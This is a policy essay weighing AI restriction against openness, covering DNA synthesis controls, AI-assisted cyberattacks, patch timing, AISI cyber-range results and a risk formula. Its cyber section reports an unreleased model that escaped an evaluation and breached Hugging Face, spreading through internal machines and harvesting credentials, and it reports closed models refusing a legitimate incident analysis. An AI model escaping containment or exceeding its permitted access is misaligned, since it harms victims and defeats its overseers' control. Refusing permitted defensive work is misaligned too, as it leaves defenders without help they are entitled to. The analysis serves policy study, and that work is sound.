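That dependence may not last. Bostrom suggested leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, but laboratories already own machines that can do it. If production becomes cheap, many more places can do it. If it becomes local, no shipment crosses a border or passes through a supplier. If it also becomes fast, inspectors have little time to notice a problem, and if it leaves no visible trace, they have to look inside the premises.

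Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that some unlicensed laboratories in the United States operated until someone discovered them by accident. Border agents can seize suspicious material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and samples from engineered organisms may look like ordinary laboratory supplies.

Automation could make supervision easier or harder. Earlier this year, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If such laboratories remain large commercial services, they offer another place to check customers. If they become small, cheap machines that anyone can own, the need for practical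 skill, which held back the novices in Hong's trial, may no longer be a safeguard.

Physical controls would probably expand in response. Sentinel Bio is already starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. It also wants to combine information from different parts of the supply chain to improve how signs of misuse are reported to the police. Each addition is reasonable, because a buyer who looks harmless to each supplier may look suspicious to someone who sees all the purchases. But whoever sees all the purchases also has a detailed record of who is doing what in biology.

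As long as that record covers only specialised suppliers and their professional customers, it is much less intrusive than monitoring what everyone asks an AI model. Locks on the machines can keep monitoring this narrow for longer, because a government then supervises the few companies that make the machines rather than each person who uses one. The locks stop helping once people can disable them or build a machine from ordinary parts. After that, a government that still wanted to prevent production would have to watch purchases of common goods and search private homes. The critics' alternative would then require the same mass surveillance that they fear from AI restrictions, including surveillance of people who had never used AI.

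Once people can make synthetic DNA cheaply without a supplier, restricting AI would not be an easy alternative, because capable biological models would probably be cheap by then too. Masks, clean air and early detection would still work, since they don't depend on finding the attacker first. They take years to put in place, so governments would have to begin while most people who want synthetic DNA still have to order it from a supplier.

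## Cyberattacks, which need no physical production

A cyberattacker needs only a computer, an internet connection and code, so there is no physical production to control. The alternative to restricting AI is therefore to fix software flaws before attackers can use them, and to build networks that limit the harm any remaining flaw can do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues for this approach. It compares AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, and recommends that policy concentrate on hardening and monitoring the systems where people use AI.

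### From a flaw to an attack or a patch

Both sides start by finding a flaw. An attacker then writes an exploit, delivers it to the target, and usually has to move from the first computer to others before reaching anything worth stealing or encrypting. A defender has to get a repair onto every affected computer, which involves several groups of people:

1. Whoever found the flaw confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
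2. The maintainers write a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw.
3. They test the patch and release it.
4. Everyone who uses the software installs it.

AI can help the attacker at every step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers connected an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that it could plan a step, check the result and try something else. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses, and the tools did nothing that an ordinary criminal couldn't already do.

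AI mostly helps defenders with the first steps, finding flaws and drafting patches. The later steps still depend on people, who now have far more to do. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November, up from an average of around 100 a month last year, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). IT departments can't safely install them all on the day they come out, because updates sometimes break things. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that one Microsoft update in April could make the servers that manage a company's logins restart repeatedly. Also in April, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that current patch cycles "were not built for this environment", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

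How long the last step takes depends heavily on the software. In October, a researcher showed that an Indian company had generated some secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out and use them to impersonate websites. Hackaday reports that Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Firefox in under three. Other software that trusts the same certificates will take much longer, because much of it has no comparable way to update itself.

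By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install it. AI makes this secrecy less reliable. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, told users that several flaws found with AI had later turned up in a different researcher's work. They will now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. This overlap is dangerous for anyone who patches slowly, but it also suggests that patching works, because defenders are probably fixing some of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use.

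### Attacks on simulated networks

The most detailed public measurements of attacking ability come from UK AISI's simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range on which AISI tested Kimi K3, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

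Neither range had anyone defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with three separate internal networks, protective software on the machines and no deliberately planted way in. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that two models had succeeded.

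| Range | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
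| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168 of computation, while GPT-6 Astra needed 43 hours and $429.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to alarms, and one of Windows' standard protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. An error in the set-up also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network was small and used no cloud services, whereas most real organisations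 depend on them.

However, the simulated network had no real users or neglected old machines, and it may have been more secure than many working company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He does not think the test shows that they could get past a capable security team.

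A separate test suggests why such a team still matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at every task in finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 85%. But it scored only 52% on tasks that required it to avoid detection, about the same as the older model's 51%, and it failed against fully hardened targets. If this pattern holds in real networks, AI has become much better at breaking in but not at hiding, and organisations that watch their networks closely can still catch it.

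### What defenders achieved with early access

The partners in Project Glasswing easily found software flaws using Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. These companies employ people who can fix the code.

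Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By 22 May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). A patch took two weeks on average. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The company expected many more patches, since most of the 90-day period still lay ahead.

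Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted the entries in the public register of Anthropic's Glasswing project in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his results. The project had by then identified 37,966 possible flaws. The register listed 5,276 as real and distinct, and maintainers had fixed 217 of them. Since September, the register had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

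The register probably omits some repairs. In September it showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, and Garrity (2026) could not explain the difference in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company released too little detail for anyone to check its figures. But even if the register omits half of the repairs, maintainers have fixed fewer than one in ten of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

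The reports also vary in quality. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had checked 34 by early November. He found that 19 described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as minor. Checking false reports takes time that maintainers could spend writing patches.

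These results count against both sides. A head start for defenders is worth much less than supporters of restriction assume if repairs aren't made in time. But critics can't blame restricted access for the delay in repairing open-source software, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. If thousands more people searched the same projects with Mythos, the queue would probably get longer. Paying maintainers and filtering out bad reports would help more than any change in who can use the model.

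Wider access helps organisations that can fix the flaws they find. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic says they could move this quickly because they didn't have to report the flaws to outside volunteers.

### The Hugging Face defence

Defenders also need capable models during an attack, and the July breach of Hugging Face is the best-known example. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data processing to run the attacker's code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of machines. An AI-assisted alarm system connected the warning signs.

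When closed models refused to analyse the attacker's actions, staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure.

A vetting programme could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined one before the attack, but it might not have kept the data private. Anthropic's programme, for example, requires most participants to let the company retain their data. A firm whose passwords have just been stolen has good reason not to send them to anyone else. Keeping such data private is an advantage of open weights that better filters on closed models would not remove.

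But the case does not show that developers should publish their most capable models. GLM-5.2 analysed the attack well enough, although it is much worse at carrying out attacks than the best closed models. Defenders may often manage with a model several months behind the frontier. Hugging Face also has AI engineers and suitable hardware, which a small hospital or town council usually lacks. The model helped explain the attack, but staff still had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

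The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the incident arose during its own evaluation. No criminal had downloaded an open model or deceived a provider, so neither a ban on open weights nor stricter vetting of customers would have stopped the breach. It is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals would misuse open models. But it shows that keeping a model from the public doesn't protect anyone if its developer can't contain it.

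### How much protection a delay buys

Suppose that defenders find a flaw with a restricted model and release a patch immediately. After *L* months, an open model gives attackers the same ability to find and exploit it. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the patch every *H* months, the share still exposed when the attackers catch up is

(1/2)^(*L*/*H*)

If the lag is five months and the exposed share halves every two months, the share falls to about 18% over that time. Other lags and patching rates give very different results.

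| Time for half of the remaining systems to install the patch | Exposed after a 3-month lag | Exposed after a 5-month lag | Exposed after a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 35% | 18% | 3% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% | 31% |
| 24 months | 92% | 87% | 75% |

The share of systems left exposed depends only on the ratio of the lag to the halving time, so patching twice as fast protects as many systems as doubling the length of the restriction. With a five-month lag, cutting the halving time from two months to one lowers the exposed share from 18% to 3%. Without faster patching, a government would have to extend the lag to ten months to get the same result. The US government gave its agencies three days to patch one OpenSSH flaw in November, and the NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

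The example leaves out the time before a patch exists. If confirming the flaw, reporting it and writing the patch take two months, users have only three of the five months to install it, and 35% of systems remain exposed.

An average patching rate can also hide a group that hardly patches at all. If the number of exposed systems halves every two weeks among 80% of systems and every two years among the other 20%, about 17% of all systems are still exposed after five months, almost the same as in the original example. But five more months of restriction reduce that only to 15%, compared with 3% in the original example, because nearly all the systems still exposed belong to the slow group. Restriction helps these systems very little unless someone uses the time to repair or replace them.

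Protecting 82% of machines also does not protect 82% of organisations, since an attacker needs only one way in. If an organisation has ten machines facing the internet and each independently has an 18% chance of being unprotected, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. In practice, one IT department usually patches all ten together, so the true figure is probably lower. The risk is still a good reason to limit what an attacker can reach from any single machine.

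### Whether cyber damage would be catastrophic

Victims of most cyberattacks so far have been able to repair the damage, and have strengthened their defences in response. In late November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced it to take several online services down for days. Pension and benefit payments continued as normal, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack appeared to have involved AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a rapid review of cyber defences across government. Hugging Face changed its alarms after the July breach so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

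People who expect cyber harm to stay manageable can also point to how few flaws attackers use. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year, only around 200 had appeared by mid-November on the American government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. The list can't include flaws exploited only in attacks that nobody has noticed. It also mostly reflects a period when few people had the skill to write an exploit, and AI is making that skill more widely available.

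The opposing fear is of attacks on the services that everyone else needs in order to recover. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it warned of consequences for economies, public safety and national security if these capabilities spread. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack need not threaten the country's survival. British meat suppliers recently found that their fridges had warmed up overnight, which spoils food, after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use.

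Whether a country can recover depends largely on how many attacks happen at once. Suppose its specialists can restore 20 hospitals a week. They can keep up with attackers who disable ten a week, but if attackers disable 1,000 on the same day through a flaw in shared software, the last hospital waits 50 weeks. Skilled labour used to limit how many targets a criminal group could attack at the same time. A thousand simultaneous attacks would cost $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of $168 per attack in Zero Energy. Many of the attempts would fail, because real attackers would also have to get in, avoid detection and obtain a model without safeguards, but the price alone would not deter a well-funded group.

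Even losing 1,000 hospitals for months would fall far short of what Bostrom means by the devastation of civilisation. It could still kill many people, and an attack that also destroyed electrical transformers would slow every other repair. The realistic worst case for cyber misuse is therefore a long national emergency. That would justify some restriction, but much less restriction than a pandemic pathogen would.

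If the damage from cyberattacks stays recoverable, a restriction is worth keeping only while defenders are using the added time to fix vulnerabilities. Governments can let it lapse when patching slows down, and respond to the attacks that follow as they do now. Ending the restriction too early or too late would do harm, but governments could correct either mistake.

If simultaneous attacks on infrastructure are a serious possibility, there is a case for restricting some skills for longer, such as the ability to attack industrial equipment. But the systems that matter most are often the slowest to patch. If the share still exposed halved every two years, it would take more than six and a half years to fall to 10%. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. No plausible restriction can keep those abilities out of reach for long enough, so anyone who fears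 this kind of attack has the strongest reason to want old systems replaced or taken off the internet, as the NCSC advises, before open models catch up.

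## Weighing misuse against concentration of power

People who fear an engineered pandemic and people who fear an AI-assisted dictatorship both worry about rare disasters that may be impossible to undo. Keeping a dangerous model from the public can lower the first risk and raise the second. A short formula shows what someone has to believe to think this trade-off is worthwhile.

Let m be the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse, and c the yearly chance that whoever controls AI begins a lasting abuse of power. Each has one value if the capability is open to everyone and another if it is restricted. D_m and D_c stand for the damage each disaster would do, and B for the benefits people lose in a year because of the restriction. Restriction is the better policy when

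(m_open − m_restricted) × D_m > (c_restricted − c_open) × D_c + B

The left side is the average yearly harm that restriction prevents, and the right side is what it costs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two disasters are equally bad and nobody loses any benefits from restriction, so that D_m = D_c and B = 0. The chance of catastrophic misuse is 1.0% a year if the capability is open and 0.4% if it is restricted, so restriction lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. If restriction also adds 0.3 points to the risk of an abuse of power, it prevents more harm than it causes.

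Now suppose that physical controls, such as checks on DNA orders, stop 80% of attempts under either policy. The chance of misuse falls to 0.2% if the capability is open and 0.08% if it is restricted, so restriction prevents only 0.12 points of misuse risk. It still adds 0.3 points to the risk of concentrated power, so it now does more harm than good. The two policies would be equally good if the controls stopped half of the attempts.

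Nobody has measured what share of attempts real controls would stop. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, but that figure doesn't measure how many attempts the screening would stop.

Other defences have a similar effect on the comparison. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or costlier, from defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. Avoidance and defence lower both values of m, while remedy lowers D_m. If protective equipment halved the damage from a pandemic, the original gap of 0.6 points would count for only 0.3, and restriction would break even.

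Setting B at zero favours restriction. If each disaster would cost $10 trillion, restriction's 0.3-point advantage in the first case is worth $30 billion a year, and it disappears if the discoveries and cheaper services people lose are worth more than that. Bernardi and colleagues point out that withholding knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. Businesses would also lose something. *Cui Bono*, published in the newsletter AI Central, reports that a group representing 179 start-ups told the White House in July that the companies needed access to foreign open models to survive commercially.

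No physical controls narrow the gap for cyberattacks, but the damage is probably smaller. If a severe cyberattack did a tenth of the harm of a lasting abuse of power, preventing 0.6 points of attacks would be equivalent to preventing only 0.06 points of such abuses. Restriction would then clearly do more harm than good, unless the attacks themselves led to abuses of power.

### When an attack brings emergency powers

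A government that has just failed to prevent an attack may demand new powers and never give them back. People who oppose restriction because they fear such powers therefore have their own reason to want fewer attacks.

If half of all catastrophic attacks led to a lasting abuse of power, restriction without physical controls would prevent 0.6 points of attacks and therefore 0.3 points of abuse, which would cancel out the 0.3 points it adds. With physical controls, it would prevent only 0.12 points of attacks and 0.06 points of abuse, so it would still add a net 0.24 points of abuse.

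| Case | Misuse risk that restriction removes | Power risk that it adds | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No physical controls | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | Restriction, by 0.3 |
| Physical controls | 0.12 points | 0.3 points | Openness, by 0.18 |
| No physical controls, with emergency powers | 0.6 points | 0 | Restriction, by 0.6 |
| Physical controls, with emergency powers | 0.12 points | 0.24 points | Openness, by 0.12 |

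Both conclusions hold, though openness is preferable by a smaller margin than before. With these controls, openness would still be preferable even if every attack led to an abuse of power.

The feedback can change which policy is better when the political reaction does more damage than the attack. In the cyber example, restriction is much worse than the alternative if attacks have no political consequences. It is slightly better if half of them lead to lasting abuse, because at that rate it does not increase the risk from concentrated power and still prevents some damage. The two policies break even when 40% of severe cyberattacks lead to lasting abuse.

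Research on states of emergency suggests that the feedback is real, though one half is probably too high for ordinary attacks. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents, and that an emergency generally leads to substantially more repression. Governments declare fewer emergencies in election years, perhaps because voters dislike them, which suggests that working elections weaken the feedback.

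*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the increase at 75%. If a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, so most emergencies would still do no lasting harm. Part of the increase may also arise because democracies already in trouble are more likely to declare emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

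*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13%, as unlawful, and finds that autocracies break their constitutions more often than democracies do. The 13% figure is only a rough guide to how often emergencies lead to lasting abuse, because a lawful emergency can do permanent damage and an unlawful one can end quickly. If 13% of attacks led to lasting abuse, restriction without physical controls would still add about 0.22 points to the risk of concentrated power. But an attack that killed millions could provoke a much stronger reaction than the emergencies in these studies did.

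Restriction could also make a government's reaction to an attack worse, because a government that already decides who may use the best models needs fewer new powers to exploit an emergency. Suppose that every attack led to abuse under restriction, but only half did under openness. Without physical controls, the yearly chance of abuse following an attack would be 0.4% under restriction and 0.5% under openness, so restriction would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points, not 0.3.

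### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the probabilities the formula needs. The best available estimates for biology come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a July 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if governments required closed weights and DNA screening, and developers protected their models against jailbreaks.

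These answers suggest that precautions could remove most of the added risk. But the experts judged restrictions on AI and physical controls as one package, so their answers do not show how much of the 0.85-point reduction comes from each, which is the information needed to choose between the two policies.

The institute later surveyed 77 people about the novice laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the same median risk of 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If restriction prevents 60% of the risk, as in the invented example, it removes 0.6 percentage points at the top of that range, 0.18 at the median and 0.003 at the bottom. The reduction would outweigh the 0.3 points of power risk only near the top. Neither survey asked about power risk, so the 0.3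 points remain a guess.

Most participants had expected AI to help the novices more than it did. When they learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The virologists predicted the trial's results less accurately than the generalist forecasters did, so subject knowledge did not make the estimates reliable.

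The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. In the first, experts said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, yet the median estimate in the second survey, which began later, was still 0.3%. Different people answered a slightly different question, but the gap suggests that such conditional forecasts should not be treated as measurements.

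An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) criticises seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe and argues that people should examine how a technology would lead to a disaster. The formula still helps with this because it shows which facts would change the decision. Someone who doesn't know whether m is 1% or 0.01% may still be able to find out whether suppliers catch test orders, or whether a restriction blocks something attackers can't get elsewhere.

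The formula also compares single years, but publishing a model's weights affects every later year. Suppose that defences against some danger will take ten years to build. There is a 20% chance that publishing a new model would add 0.6 points of misuse risk every year until then, and an 80% chance that it would add none. Keeping the model private adds 0.3 points of power risk a year. As before, the numbers are invented and the two disasters are equally bad.

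- Publishing at once adds 1.2 points of risk over the ten years on average.
- Keeping the model private for all ten years adds 3 points.
- Testing it for a year, then publishing it unless it proves dangerous, adds 0.84 points if the tests are reliable. The first year costs 0.3 points, and the 20% chance of nine more years of restriction costs another 0.54.

Testing first is therefore better than immediate release, which is better than a permanent restriction. A delay is valuable only if the people in charge will act on what they learn during it, including by giving up control.

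Restriction also stops helping once attackers have an equivalent model. In the first worked example, if somebody publishes one after five months, a year-long restriction prevents only 0.25 points of misuse but adds 0.3 points of power risk. A restriction that ended after five months would still be worthwhile, because it would add only about 0.13 points of power risk if that risk built up evenly over the year.

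Finally, the people who enforce a restriction may misuse the model themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misuse risk depends centrally on who has access, and it includes among possible misusers designers who adapt an AI system's behaviour and goals to their own preferences. A developer's staff have the model whether or not the public does, so much of this danger is the same under both policies. But restriction leaves the victims of such misuse with weaker tools for defence. According to the industry letter Microsoft published in July, closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If m_restricted counts only attackers from the public, it makes restriction look safer than it is.

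### Proposals between openness and central control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wider diffusion is automatically safe, because the results depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. The risk that a restriction concentrates power therefore depends partly on how lawmakers design it. Five proposals try to keep some of the protection against misuse without creating permanent gatekeepers, but each leaves some power concentrated and some misuse possible.

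| Proposal | Power it leaves concentrated | Misuse it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that expire | Whoever can renew the limit | Attacks after the limit ends, on anything defenders haven't protected |
| Higher thresholds for less reversible releases | Whoever sets the thresholds and judges the evidence | Attacks that use abilities the tests missed |
| Defender-first access with a release date | Whoever chooses the first users | Leaks or misuse by those users, and attacks on slow defenders after the date |
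| Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases | A few leading companies, and the evaluators who approve the releases | Anything the published models can do once users remove the safeguards |
| Safety tests for open and closed models alike | The testers and whoever writes the tests | Attacks with models from countries that don't require the tests |

An expiry date makes officials justify keeping a restriction, rather than making others justify ending it. The June order against Fable had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate Fable's release. But a government can renew a temporary power or make it permanent. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it several times, and let it end in 2017 only as a new counterterrorism law took effect. Politicians may have wanted to keep some of the emergency powers.

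A better rule would end a restriction automatically unless officials showed publicly that attackers still had no equivalent model and that defenders were using the time. This would suit cyber, where late repairs still help. In biology, opening access automatically on a fixed date could be disastrous if clean air and early detection were not yet in place. Lawmakers could instead vote publicly on whether to continue a biological limit when it was due to expire, which would give them more responsibility and more power.

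The second proposal would require more evidence of safety for decisions that are harder to reverse. A company can withdraw access to a service the next day, so it would need less evidence to offer access than to publish the weights. The rules would also be stricter for models that tests had shown to be dangerous.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies a similar principle through three tiers of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Stronger models for research would require registration and proof of identity. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for approved purposes. The paper warns against both releasing every new capability without limits and restricting low-risk models out of fear of frontier systems. The lower tiers would preserve much of the political benefit of open models, but someone would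 still have to decide who gets access to the top tier.

Common thresholds would correct an inconsistency that Özcan and colleagues describe. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction and kept its weights private, whereas DeepSeek published R1 with minimal constraints even though it scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the weapons risk, so R1 may have been safer in that respect, but no shared test existed to compare the two models.

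The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July, would require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers, and would apply a full licensing scheme to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes critics' fear that officials could later lower those thresholds to reach open models. Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the whole bill, replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anybody may publish any model. He is right, but a law could still require a new vote before officials extended licensing to smaller developers. This would protect open development better than a promise of restraint, though it might delay the response to a small but dangerous biological model.

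A threshold for public release also does not restrict use inside the company, and internal use gives outsiders less warning of what is coming. If a model is too dangerous to release, regulators should ask whether the developer's staff can use it safely.

Defender-first access gives those who protect systems or public health a capability before everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes a framework for such access in cybersecurity, concedes that different levels of access are hard to justify or calibrate without more detailed threat models. Choosing the first users also gives a company commercial power. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an April analysis in ProMarket argued that Project Glasswing could violate American antitrust law because its members got exclusive access to Mythos Preview.

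A published release date would reduce that power, since companies would have less reason to seek Anthropic's favour if everyone could use the model in six months. The date should be brought forward if somebody publishes an equivalent open model, because the restriction would then mostly keep the capability from people who obey the rules. An earlier date leaves more unpatched systems exposed, but a later one gives the first users a longer advantage. In biology, the model released to everyone could be a version without the dangerous knowledge, if techniques such as data filtering work on large models.

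The Manhattan Institute's October plan, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, would give AI companies antitrust protection in return for scheduled open releases (Manhattan Institute, *New Policy Memo*). This would address a real legal problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as competitors restricting output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

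American antitrust officials doubt that companies need a new exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Officials said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but that statement does not clearly cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

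The exemption is therefore of little use to companies that only want to exchange warnings, and most useful to those that want to agree on when to build or release models. Those agreements would also give them the most power over the market. A narrow exemption would be safer, but it might not persuade a company to give away a valuable model. Congress could allow only agreements whose terms a government agency had publicly approved. This would reduce secret coordination but give the agency more influence.

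The plan also depends on finding models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's secrets. Gupta and colleagues think such models exist but call the range narrow. Cyber risks may narrow it further, because models that are better at programming are usually also better at attacking software. New American models could still make ordinary users safer. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI test in which common jailbreaks made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. But criminals who download an American model can remove its refusals too.

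In July, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for both open and closed models. These would remove the advantage a developer now gains by skipping tests. They would also give the tester a lot of power, and the leading companies would probably help write the tests because they have much of the expertise. As *The “Safety” Cartel* observes, a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

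In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in AI sincerely believe their safety warnings. But he sees a conflict of interest when the companies giving those warnings face cheaper rivals. Independent testers could consult the companies without letting them decide whether a rival passes.

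Open and closed models should be held to the same limit on danger but tested differently. A closed model can pass partly because of its filters and monitoring, as long as the developer keeps them running and secures the weights. Testers of an open model have to assume that users will remove its safeguards and train it further, so open models would fail more often even under a fair rule. Testers who disregarded safeguards for every model could block closed models that people can use safely through a service, while testers who trusted them for every model would approve open models that criminals could alter within hours.
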